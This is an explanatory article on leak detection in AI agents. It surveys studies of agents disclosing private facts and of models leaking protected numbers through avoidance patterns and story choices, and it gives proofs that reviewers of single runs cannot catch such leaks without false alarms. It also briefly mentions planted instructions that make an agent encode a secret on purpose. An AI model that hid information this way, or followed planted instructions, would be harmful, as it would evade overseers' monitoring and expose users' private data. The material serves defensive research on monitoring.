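For Shannon leakage, Yasuoka and Terauchi show that no k works even for a single fixed q above zero. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different secrets and gets 1,000 different outputs. If those are all the secrets, the leak is about 10 bits by both measures. But if the program accepts 2³⁰ secrets (roughly a billion) and gives a single new output for all the untested ones, its Shannon leakage is only about 0.00003 bits, because the output is almost always the same. Its min-entropy leakage is still about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible outputs.

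Adding enough secrets that share one output can bring the Shannon leakage below any limit. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) conclude that a limit on Shannon leakage is a hyperliveness property, so no finite set of runs can refute it.

This conclusion assumes no upper limit on the number of possible secrets. If a tester knows that the secret has nine digits and that nothing else affects the output, a billion runs cover every case and settle the question for either measure. Yasuoka and Terauchi point out that exhaustive testing is practical only when there are very few possible inputs.

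Low inputs cause a similar difficulty for min-entropy. The formula ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 applies to programs without low inputs, but an AI agent receives at least a task. Suppose a program prints its secret in response to one public command and reveals nothing in response to any other. If the measure averages over all commands, adding harmless commands lowers the measured leak. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that the averaged version is not k-safety for any k, even if q is fixed.

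The solution is to measure the worst case with channel capacity, the highest Shannon leakage that any probability distribution over the inputs can produce. For deterministic programs, it depends on the low input that allows the largest number of distinct outputs. A limit of q bits on channel capacity is again (⌊2^q⌋ + 1)-safety, and the runs that show a violation must all have the same low input. For an agent, this would mean keeping the task the same and changing only the secret.

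### Why statistical tests ask a different question

The number k is how many runs are enough to prove a violation, but finding those runs can take far more. For example, suppose a login page protects a nine-digit secret and always receives the same guess. Two runs, one where the secret matches the guess and one where it doesn't, would prove that the output depends on the secret. But a tester who chose the secret at random for each run would need a billion runs on average to get a match.

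The leakage formulas also assume that a program is deterministic, which agents built on language models usually aren't. The assistant that tosses a coin has two possible outputs, so counting outputs would suggest a leak of one bit, although the assistant leaks nothing. To tell such an assistant from a leaky one, a tester has to compare how often each output occurs.

Probabilistic noninterference uses this comparison, and Clarkson and Schneider classify it as hypersafety for systems with a finite number of states. In their model, traces record the probability of each step, so a finite set of traces can determine exactly how likely an output is and prove a violation with certainty. But a reviewer who sees only which slot an assistant offered has to estimate this probability from repeated runs.

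A statistical test treats the observed runs as a random sample and calculates how likely they would be if the system complied. A proof that a system violates a k-safety requirement doesn't need that assumption, because it holds whatever the unseen runs are like. A statistical test can't provide certainty, but it can provide strong evidence where a logical proof from runs is impossible. If 1,000 randomly chosen responses all take about ten seconds, an average of one second over all runs is possible but very hard to believe.

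Suppose a tester suspects that the scheduling assistant tends to offer ten for an ordinary meeting and eleven for an interview. The tester runs it once in each situation and sees exactly this. An assistant that makes the suspected offer 90% of the time in each situation would produce this pair 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). But one that tosses a fair coin would produce it 25% of the time, so a single pair is weak evidence. The chance that ten independent pairs all come out this way is about 12% for the first assistant and one in a million for the second. The number of runs a tester needs therefore depends on how strongly the secret affects the output and how many false alarms the tester will accept.

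## How can a secret leak from runs that never state it?

An outside observer can learn a secret by combining many runs, just as a tester can combine them to detect a small leak. Each run may reveal very little, and none has to mention the secret. This is one kind of gradual leakage. In another kind, the agent writes down the secret in pieces, which makes the leak much easier to find.

### Three ways to leak a PIN gradually

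Suppose an assistant knows that its user's PIN is 4271 and must keep it private. It could leak the PIN gradually in three ways:

| What the assistant does | Where a reader can find the PIN |
|---|---|
| Writes that the PIN starts with 42, and a few messages later that it ends with 71 | In the trace of that run |
| Writes the first half in a conversation on Monday and the second half in another on Friday | In the two traces together |
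| Never writes any part of the PIN, but picks slightly different "random" numbers than it would with another PIN | Nowhere, even in all the traces together |

Only the dependence in the last row is strictly relational, meaning a reviewer has to compare runs with different secrets to establish it.

If the Monday and Friday conversations both took place, the operator can join their logs and treat the result as the trace of one long run. The rule that this log must never contain the whole PIN is then an ordinary safety property rather than a relational one. The earlier example of a secret split into shares is similar, but its requirement covered every run the system could produce.

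Joining logs doesn't help with the random numbers. The PIN was 4271 in every run, so a joined log of any length contains no run with a different PIN for comparison.

Researchers published studies of all three in 2026, and their results differ on whether leakage really builds up over time.

### Statements within one run

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between two agents. One agent had a task, such as negotiating with a landlord, and a memory containing personal facts about its user. Only some of these facts were appropriate to share for the task. A judge model counted a fact as leaked only if a message explicitly stated all of it, so the study measured statements within individual runs.

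Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, leaked about 1.6% of private facts in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn conversations. A larger Qwen model showed no increase, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 1% at both lengths. Within the six-turn conversations, almost every model leaked most in the first or second turn and less in each turn after that.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found a similar concentration near the start when several agents worked together. They ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law with two different values of a protected fact, for a total of 970 runs of up to 20 turns each. They recorded when the protected value first appeared in the agents' messages to each other, their final answers, their visible reasoning and logs, or the documents they produced, which the paper calls behavioural channels. An appearance counted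 only if the value was stated, either word for word or in a paraphrase, so this part of the study also measured statements within one run.

| Turns | First disclosures | Share of all first disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.1% | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 60.5% | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 6.1% | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 22.2% | 7 |

Although longer runs gave the agents more chances to disclose the value, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that 60.5% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns, the first transition they measured. If first disclosures had accumulated steadily, about half would have come in the last ten turns.

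Disclosure also depended heavily on the type of message. Agents disclosed the protected value 26% of the time when a message asked them to confirm something, and less than 3% of the time for every other type of message. Because the researchers scripted the turns, the early peak may partly reflect when the script asked for confirmation.

A leak can also begin before the agent answers its user. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) traced where private facts first escaped as agents moved information between business tools. About 37% of first leaks happened when an agent turned a stored record into a ticket, which more people could read. A reviewer who saw only the final answer could miss such a leak, but the full trace of the run contains both the record and the ticket.

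### Facts that come together across sessions

An agent with long-term memory can also combine facts from separate conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session shows that the user is going to counselling, but together they reveal the service, the place and the date. The agent might then mention these details in a packing list for the appointment, although the list doesn't need them.

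Yang and colleagues built a test called MemJoin from 288 invented cases like this. They checked that other models could work out the sensitive fact from the full history, but not from any one session. They then gave an agent an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, and one of six memory systems supplied up to five stored notes. A case counted as a disclosure if the agent stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts.

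| What the agent could see | Cases with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| No earlier sessions | 0% |
| Notes that a memory system retrieved | 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the system |
| All earlier sessions in full | 22.9% |

MemJoin tests pieces of a secret that appear in different runs, but it counts a leak when the agent combines them in one answer. From then on, the trace of a single session contains the disclosure. Before that, a reviewer would have to join the logs to notice the danger.

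The pieces are dangerous only if someone can tell that they concern the same person. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the names and reference numbers that linked one record to another. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible after the change, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system, from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the agent saw all the original sessions. Checking whether each sensitive value was still in memory would have missed this difference.

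Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied much longer histories. They used a language model to play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from US census data, such as age, occupation and health insurance. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant, which could consult summaries of earlier sessions in one condition but not in the other. The researchers kept summaries in both conditions and had a model infer the attributes from the whole accumulated record, so their study also concerns information spread over different runs.

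Averaged over four assistant models, inferences from the record were correct for 59.3% of attributes with memory and 53.3% without it. Both figures include lucky guesses, since some attributes have only two possible values, one of which may be much more common. The six-percentage-point difference is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

The gap generally widened over the sessions, although in one model, memory reduced leakage for up to the first half of the run. Kaneko and colleagues explain the later increase as a loop in which the assistant mentions something it remembers or has guessed, the user confirms it or lets it pass, and the next summary records it more firmly. To test this, they removed the assistant's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Later disclosures of those attributes fell about twice as much as expected from the effect on the user's next message,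 so each mention also made further mentions more likely.

The study also included a pilot with eight people over 30 sessions each. For all eight, the model inferred more attributes correctly for the first time while memory was on than while it was off. That supports the direction of the effect, but eight people are too few to show its size.

Leakage built up in this study, unlike in most of Ogundoyin and Ikram's runs. The results are compatible because an agent can disclose a single protected value for the first time only once, while a record of 24 attributes can keep growing. Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for protected values that no one had stated but that a reader could infer from context or by combining messages, and confirmed none in 179,098 checks. MemJoin's cases, in contrast, contain pieces designed to fit together.

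### How small leaks add up

When an agent never states the secret, an observer has to learn it from how the outputs depend on it. The PIN shows how much evidence this takes. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if all are equally likely, a PIN holds

log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. Thirteen answers have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 10,000 PINs. Fourteen answers have 16,384, so 14 is the fewest answers that can always identify the PIN.

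To find the PIN with 14 answers, the observer needs each one to split the remaining PINs roughly in half. The first answer could show whether the PIN is at least 5,000, the second which half of the remaining 5,000 contains it, and so on. An assistant that offers ten o'clock for one half of the PINs and eleven for the other gives the same information as one that answers "yes" or "no".

Most answers reveal far less. The first PIN guess on a login page reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, and trying PINs one by one takes about 5,000 guesses on average. But a limit on each run alone can't prevent the faster attack. A rule that lets each run leak at most one bit would permit all 14 answers.

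Language models add randomness, so an output usually makes some secrets more likely without ruling out the others. An observer who knows how often the model gives each output can combine the evidence by multiplying likelihoods. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the outputs from n runs with the same secret. For each possible secret s, the observer calculates

P(r₁ | s) × P(r₂ | s) × … × P(rₙ | s),

where P(r | s) is the probability of output r if the secret is s. If all secrets were equally likely at first, the best guess is the one with the highest product. This assumes that the runs are independent once the secret is fixed.

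For example, suppose an assistant offers the earlier of two free slots in 60% of runs if its user is looking for a new job, and in 40% if not. Each early offer multiplies the odds of a job search by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each late offer divides them by 1.5. If the odds start out even, six early and four late offers raise them only to 1.5² = 2.25 to 1. The same proportion over 100 offers, 60 early and 40 late, raises them to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, even though no single offer is suspicious.

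An answer this noisy provides at most 0.029 bits, so learning a whole PIN reliably would take at least about 460 of them, compared with 14 perfect answers.

### Recovering a number from harmless replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on real models. The researchers gave eight proprietary models a secret number and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They asked for the secret directly 160 times, and the models refused every time.

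The researchers then made harmless requests that didn't mention the secret, such as for a list of random numbers, a recipe or a quiz. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten replies to each request. They used most of the replies to train decoders, mainly small language models, to predict the secret, and tested the decoders on the rest. The decoders received only text, as any customer of the models would. The experiment measured how outputs depend on the secret, which every decoder learned from runs with many different secrets.

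| Length of the secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always right for six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole number always right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number right 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of the digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% per digit |

These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model and length. With two digits, the training data included every number in the test, so the decoder could learn what replies look like for each possible secret. An attacker could also train on every two-digit number, since there are only 100. The 82% for four digits is more impressive because the decoder hadn't trained on the numbers in the test.

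The researchers reached 82% by recovering the digits one at a time. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for random four-digit numbers and guessed the first digit of the secret from the reply. Then they asked for numbers that started with that digit, guessed the second digit, and so on. Without this method, they recovered 44% of the four-digit secrets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same method lowered recovery from 44% to 23%.

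Longer secrets leaked mainly through their first digits. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best decoder always recovered the first digit of an eight-digit secret but was much less accurate on the later ones.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano largely resisted leaking longer secrets. Fairoze and colleagues report that decoding never beat chance for either model when secrets had four or more digits. But in their separate results for the first digit of eight-digit secrets, decoding accuracy was over 30% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 19% for GPT-5.4 nano, where chance is 10%. Both models also leaked one-digit secrets, which could be decoded almost perfectly from Grok 4.1 Fast.

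### Why avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak the secret by avoiding it. Suppose a model must protect the number 42, and someone asks it for 20 random two-digit numbers. A list that contains 42 could look like a leak, so the model leaves 42 out. One such list isn't unusual, because if the model picked evenly from all 100 possibilities, any particular number would be missing from 82% of lists.

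But an observer who collects 50 lists has 1,000 numbers. A number the model is free to use has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing among them. If 42 is the only number missing, it is probably the secret, even though a reviewer who searches the replies for 42 will find nothing. Real models prefer some numbers to others, so a decoder first has to learn what the model usually picks.

To measure avoidance, Fairoze and colleagues compared how often each model wrote the secret with how often it would appear by chance:

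suppression = 1 − (observed rate of the secret / chance rate).

A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as chance predicts. Models that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Eight models is a small sample, though, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among three leaky models, the correlation was only 0.50, which could easily be due to chance.

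Two further tests support the explanation. In one, the researchers put several other numbers of the same length into the model's instructions or notes. The decoder recovered only the protected number. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and two-digit numbers, for example, it found the protected number 54% of the time and the others 0.2%. If models leaked whatever numbers they had read, the others should have leaked too.

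In the other test, the researchers changed how strongly they told the model to protect a two-digit secret:

| Share of digits recovered (chance 10%) | Long, formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, stronger instructions made the secret easier to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely under every wording and leaked about equally each time. These results are better evidence of a cause than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the instruction themselves. However, they had trained the decoders only on replies to the standard instruction, which could explain some of the drop in recovery with the short sentence.

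### Open-ended text, stories and actions

In the number experiments, the attacker has to know how long the secret is, because each decoder predicts a fixed number of digits. The attacker also has to know which model wrote the replies, or have a decoder that carries over from a similar model, and be able to collect thousands of replies to train the decoder.

The leak can also depend on whether the instructions single out a particular value to protect. When Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret into a file of personal notes with several other numbers, recovery of the secret from Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 38% to 3%. Recovery from Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 60%, so hiding a secret among other data doesn't reliably stop the leak.

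Leakage also depends heavily on the type of request. Most of it came from requests for lists or tables of numbers with as many digits as the secret. Creative paragraphs, recipes and short conversations leaked almost nothing about a two-digit secret.

Open-ended replies can still reveal a smaller secret. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. They deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. For Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder that used a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning was right 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, one that used features based on reply length was right 41% of the time. Chance was 10%, and decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better. The test does not show that ordinary text can reveal a whole PIN.

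Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found without training a decoder that secrets can leak into open-ended writing. They gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. No story contained the word. A second model then read two stories with different secrets and chose which one went with a given word. For five of the seven models, it was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

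Some of these stories were easy to decode. One model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. This story alone would let a reader guess the word, but not prove that the secret had influenced the model.

Stronger instructions backfired here too. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, most wrote stories that were unusually far from it. A model that had to hide "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. For GPT-5.4, the second model now picked the right story only 9% of the time. An observer who knew this could choose the story the second model rejected and be right 91% of the time.

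Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

An agent's actions can depend on a secret, just as its words can. For example, in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2026 study of web agents, an agent's choice of which of several references to open could reveal its private context to the page.

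Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for this kind of dependence but found no clear evidence of it. They took 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the protected value, which neither run disclosed. They trained a program to tell the two runs apart using 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as how many tools they called. The program was right 56.6% of the time after five turns and exactly half the time after 20. Even the small effect at five turns may have another cause, because the researchers always generated the same member of each pair first. Their features also ignored most of the text, where Fairoze and colleagues had found the leak.

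### Inferring memories from ordinary emails

Fairoze and colleagues also tested secrets closer to what an assistant might know about its user. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected memories about one invented person, including health conditions and financial events. The model then did routine writing tasks, and a decoder tried to determine whether the model had seen a particular memory. For comparison, a second model checked each text for explicit mentions of the memory.

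The researchers scored both by their advantage, which is the share of present memories that they detected minus the share of absent memories that they wrongly reported:

| | Trained decoder | Judge that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Present memories detected | 64% | 8% |
| Absent memories wrongly reported | 32% | 2% |
| Advantage | 0.319 | 0.058 |

The decoder detected far more memories than the judge, but it also made far more mistakes. When the researchers made it as cautious as the judge, it detected 14% of the memories, compared with the judge's 8%. Most of the decoder's advantage depends on accepting many wrong reports. The test covered only one person's memories.

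In this experiment, the text states some memories and is influenced by others without stating them. In one email about changes in productivity at work, the model wrote that the user had taken four days of leave for court appearances, and both the judge and the decoder detected that memory. The model was also given a memory that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned this, and only the decoder detected it. The decoder had been trained on texts written with and without each memory, whereas the judge was given only the email.

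In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues showed that an attacker can also use planted instructions to make an agent encode a secret deliberately.

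## Could a better reviewer catch the violation from one run?

A more capable reviewer can find evidence that others overlook in a log, but capability makes no difference if the evidence isn't there.

### What a guard can enforce by watching one run

Schneider studied guards that watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Such a guard knows what has happened so far in the current run. It doesn't know what the system will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. This limits the rules it can enforce:

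1. The guard decides from this run alone, so the rule must be one that each trace meets or fails by itself.
2. If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too. The guard can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that the system will repair it, because the run could end at any moment.
3. The guard must halt a bad run after a finite number of steps, so the violation has to show by then.

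Together, these conditions define a safety property. The duty to confirm every refund fails the second condition, and noninterference already fails the first.

A reviewer who reads finished logs can also check whether a required confirmation ever arrived. But if they judge each log by itself, they still can't apply a rule that depends on other runs.

Adding more guards doesn't help either. Schneider points out that several guards working together enforce their combined rules. Ten guards that each watch one run are therefore equivalent to one guard with a longer list of rules.

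Schneider's result is only an upper limit, because guards can't enforce every safety property. For example, a guard can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file, since halting the system doesn't stop the clock. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected parts of the original account in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* and described more precisely what such guards can enforce.

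### Why a reviewer without false alarms detects nothing

Pandey and colleagues prove a similar limit for AI agents, concerning the purpose condition, which forbids disclosures that depend on unauthorised information. If a reviewer sees one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm about this condition, it will miss every violation.

The proof is short:

1. Take any trace t. As with noninterference, an agent that can produce only t satisfies the purpose condition.
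2. If that agent produced t, an alarm about t would be false.
3. The reviewer sees only t, so they would raise the same alarm whichever agent produced it. To avoid all false alarms, they have to approve t.
4. Since t could be any trace, the reviewer approves every trace, including every run of every leaky agent.

The proof does not depend on how the reviewer decides, so it applies to a person, a short program, a panel of voting models, and a model far more capable than any that exists today. It also holds when t contains everything that happened in the run, including the secret.

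However, the theorem depends on a strict meaning of "never". An alarm about t counts as false if any compliant agent could have produced t, however unlikely that agent is in practice. A reviewer who has other information about the agent, such as its code or earlier runs, can sometimes do better, but is then no longer judging from one trace alone.

### When the agent acts at random

A similar limit applies to agents that act partly at random. Suppose the log shows that the nine o'clock appointment is a confidential interview, that ten and eleven are free, and that the assistant offered eleven. Two of the assistants compared earlier could have produced this log:

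- One tosses a fair coin and leaks nothing.
- The other offers eleven in 90% of runs with an interview and 10% of runs with an ordinary meeting.

A reviewer who raises an alarm is wrong about the first assistant, and one who stays silent misses the second. Pandey and colleagues use this argument to prove that no reviewer of a single run can always give the right verdict on random agents. They state the theorem for a reviewer who can't see why the slot is busy, but the reviewer in this example can see why and still can't tell the assistants apart with certainty.

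The log does provide some evidence, though, because the leaky assistant produces it more often. Xu gives a formula for how much a reviewer can gain from such evidence. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless runs approved. Always approving scores 50%, and so does tossing a coin. For any reviewer of single traces,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV(P₀, P₁),

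where P₀ and P₁ give the probability of each trace in harmless and violating runs. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much these probabilities differ. It is 0 if every trace is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no trace can occur in both.

Applied to the two assistants, with interviews and ordinary meetings equally common, the formula gives these limits:

| What the reviewer knows | TV | Highest balanced accuracy |
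|---|---|---|
| Only which slot the assistant offered | 0 | 50% |
| The slot and the reason, and that a leaky assistant would favour eleven for interviews | 0.4 | 70% |
| The slot and the reason, but a leaky assistant could equally well favour ten for interviews | 0 | 50% |

In the middle row, the best strategy is to raise an alarm whenever the offer fits the suspected pattern. This catches 90% of the leaky assistant's runs but also raises false alarms on half of the coin-tossing assistant's runs, so the average accuracy is 70%. In the last row, the reviewer has the same log but no reason to suspect one pattern more than its opposite, so they can do no better than chance.

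Xu separates this limit from the logical theorem, which is that one trace never proves a violation, even when TV is above 0. TV measures how good a guess can be for two particular sets of runs. So a reviewer who accepts some false alarms may do much better than chance on real agents if the agents' harmful runs tend to look different from their harmless ones.

### Catching leaks at the price of false alarms

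The theorems don't limit how well a reviewer can detect harms that are trace properties, such as posting a password or sharing more than the user allowed. They also allow a reviewer to catch leaks by applying a stricter rule than the purpose condition. Schneider notes that guards said to prevent information flow work this way. The strictest rule would forbid every run, which would prevent all leaks but make the system useless.

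Some stricter rules are much more practical. Suppose an operator picks a function f that determines what the agent should disclose from the permitted information alone, and requires each trace t to satisfy

α(obs(t)) = f(low(t), D(hi(t))).

As before, low(t) is the task and other low inputs, D(hi(t)) is the part of the secret data that the agent may use, and α(obs(t)) contains the output features that count. For the scheduling assistant, the rule could be "offer the earliest free slot and give no reason". Two runs with the same task and free slots then produce the same offer, so an agent that follows the rule satisfies the purpose condition.

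A reviewer can check this rule on one run, since an assistant that offers eleven o'clock when ten is free has broken it. But the check raises false alarms on harmless agents that follow a different function, such as one that always offers the last free slot. Any agent that satisfies the purpose condition follows some function of this kind, because its permitted information always determines the relevant features of its output. From one run, a reviewer can't tell which function an agent follows, or whether it follows one at all.

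If the operator has told the assistant to offer the earliest slot, an alarm about a later one is useful even if nothing leaked, because the assistant disobeyed an instruction. Exact instructions therefore let a reviewer check for some relational problems in a single run. But this works only for tasks with few acceptable outputs, since nobody can specify in advance exactly how an email should be worded or a program fixed.

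For ordinary software, researchers have also proved that monitors must accept some false alarms. Consider a program that starts with public = 1 and temp = 0, and then does two things:

- If secret = 1, it sets temp to 1.
- If temp = 0, it sets public to 0.

| | Secret = 0 | Secret = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction | Skipped | Sets temp to 1 |
| Second instruction | Sets public to 0 | Skipped |
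| Final value of public | 0 | 1 |

The program copies the secret into public. Suppose a monitor marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it because of secret data. If the secret is 1, the monitor marks temp, but the program never changes public. If the secret is 0, the program changes public because of temp, which the monitor hasn't marked. The monitor misses the leak in both runs because each run skips the instruction that would have revealed it.

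A stricter monitor can catch every such leak, but it also rejects some safe programs. Russo and Sabelfeld prove this in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* for rules that let a variable change between secret and public during a run. If a monitor watches only the run and misses no leaks, it must reject some programs that a standard analysis of the code certifies as safe. The analysis can accept these programs because it also covers the instructions that a run skips. An AI agent is hard to analyse this way because most of its decisions come from a language model, not from lines of code.

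### Nine models and the calendar leak

Pandey and colleagues tested whether current language models behave as the theorem predicts. They used nine models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw the leaky scheduling assistant's actions one at a time and decided whether to block each one, in a run with an ordinary meeting and a run with a confidential interview. They created ten scenarios by varying the free slots, the secret reason, the wording of the task and the order of the runs, and tested each three times.

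They also tested the judges on harmless runs, where the assistant offers the same slot whatever the reason, and on an obvious violation, where the assistant follows a planted instruction to forward data to an outsider. Finally, they showed the judges both runs of the leaky assistant together.

| What the judge saw | Trials in which it raised an alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaky assistant, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
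| Harmless assistant, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine models |
| Leaky assistant, both runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

Kimi-K2.6's three alarms aren't good evidence that it noticed the leak. Each trial contained six actions, so Kimi blocked 3 of the leaky assistant's 180 actions, compared with 1 of the harmless assistant's 180. DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked 2 of the harmless assistant's 180 actions and none of the leaky assistant's. These rates are so low that the differences could easily be due to chance.

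All nine judges blocked the obvious violation every time, so they weren't just approving everything. Showing them both runs made a large difference. Llama-4-Maverick's 17 out of 30 shows that a model can still miss a leak even with the necessary evidence, so the reviewer's ability matters once it can compare runs.

The experiment's 30 trials are closer to ten independent ones, because the researchers repeated each scenario with the models' randomness set to zero. The published results also include no test with pairs of harmless runs. A judge that raised an alarm about every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30, so the scores don't show how well the judges separate leaky pairs from harmless ones.

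The judges also saw only one action at a time, although a reviewer normally reads the whole log. The theorem covers whole logs too, but this experiment doesn't show how models behave when they read them.

### Whole conversations, and a second run that the model imagines

Xu's experiments fill some of these gaps. They used nine older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model reviewed a conversation in which a customer asked an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant gave either the customer's own detail or another customer's. Xu drew both details at random from the same list of four and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. Every conversation was therefore equally likely to be harmless or a leak, and TV was 0.

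All nine models scored close to 50%, which is the best possible result. Xu then made the leaks visible by having the assistant give the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type instead of an address. A 20-line program that checked the type of each answer scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%.

Xu fixed most of this shortfall by adding one sentence that told the models to check whether the answer was the right kind of detail. The average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaks were invisible, the same sentence made no real difference, with averages of 50.3% before and 49.2% after. Better instructions helped the reviewers use evidence in the log, but didn't help when the log contained no evidence of the leak.

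Xu also tested whether models could make up for the missing run by predicting what the assistant would have said if another customer's data had been different. The reviewer then compared this prediction with the real answer.

| What the reviewer had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, and instructions to imagine a second and compare them | 50.4% |
| Two real runs, without instructions on how to compare them | 65.8% |
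| Two real runs, and instructions on how to compare them | 90.0% |

The imagined answer matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four details at random. The models usually repeated the answer they had already seen and then concluded that nothing had changed.

When the evidence was missing, the correct answer was that the conversation couldn't be verified. Xu gave the models that option, but on average they chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless conversations. An operator who saw only the verdicts wouldn't know that the reviewer was guessing.

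Reading a longer log didn't help. Xu tested seven of the models on whole agent sessions, including tool calls and results, that ran from 2 to 64 turns. When the models were given only one session, their average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because the other turns had nothing to do with the leak. In real sessions, the other turns might contain clues.

Even Xu's first version of the test contained clues by accident. Xu had written the details by hand, and checks with two language models had indicated that nobody could recognise the leaks from one conversation. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's detail was the larger or later one, so a reviewer could beat chance by suspecting large values. Xu replaced the pairs with random draws, which overturned three of the original findings.

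Identifying Xu's leak also depends less on comparing runs than identifying the calendar leak does. If the log included the customer's own record, a reviewer could check the answer against it. Six models were right every time when they were given the correct detail and told to compare it with the answer. In the calendar case, the log can include the whole calendar and still not show what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different.

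### A leak that a better guard did stop

In Pandey and colleagues' earlier test of cumulative disclosure, a better guard did help, because all the evidence was in one run. When the guard kept a running total, the agent never exceeded its disclosure limit.

The guard also raised no false alarms on harmless runs, although the researchers tested too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 5%. Unlike with the purpose condition, no theorem rules out a false-alarm rate of zero. The limit on total disclosure is a safety property, so a guard can enforce it exactly if it sees every disclosure and can stop the next one.

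### Six guardrails and two that compare runs

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails to see which of eight kinds of violations their designs could catch. These kinds include acting outside the user's task, sharing more in total than the user agreed to, and letting a secret influence a disclosure, as in the calendar case.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Kinds of violation covered, out of eight |
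|---|---|---|
| Per-tool approval | A person approves each action | 0 |
| Task Shield | Whether each action serves the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Where data came from and what depends on it | 3 |
| CaMeL | How data moves and who may receive it | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trust | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

None of the six covers the calendar leak, because none compares runs. Fides and SAFEFLOW cover everything else, although they can't catch one of the seven kinds without raising some false alarms.

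The researchers judged the guardrails by their published designs, without running the software. They gave each one credit for the most its design could support, so the real programs might catch less. Per-tool approval scored 0 because it shows people only the current action, which isn't enough information to catch these violations reliably, though people may sometimes notice that something is wrong.

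The lack of testing matters less for the calendar leak. If the software works as designed and sees one run at a time, the theorem already shows that it can't catch the leak without also raising false alarms.

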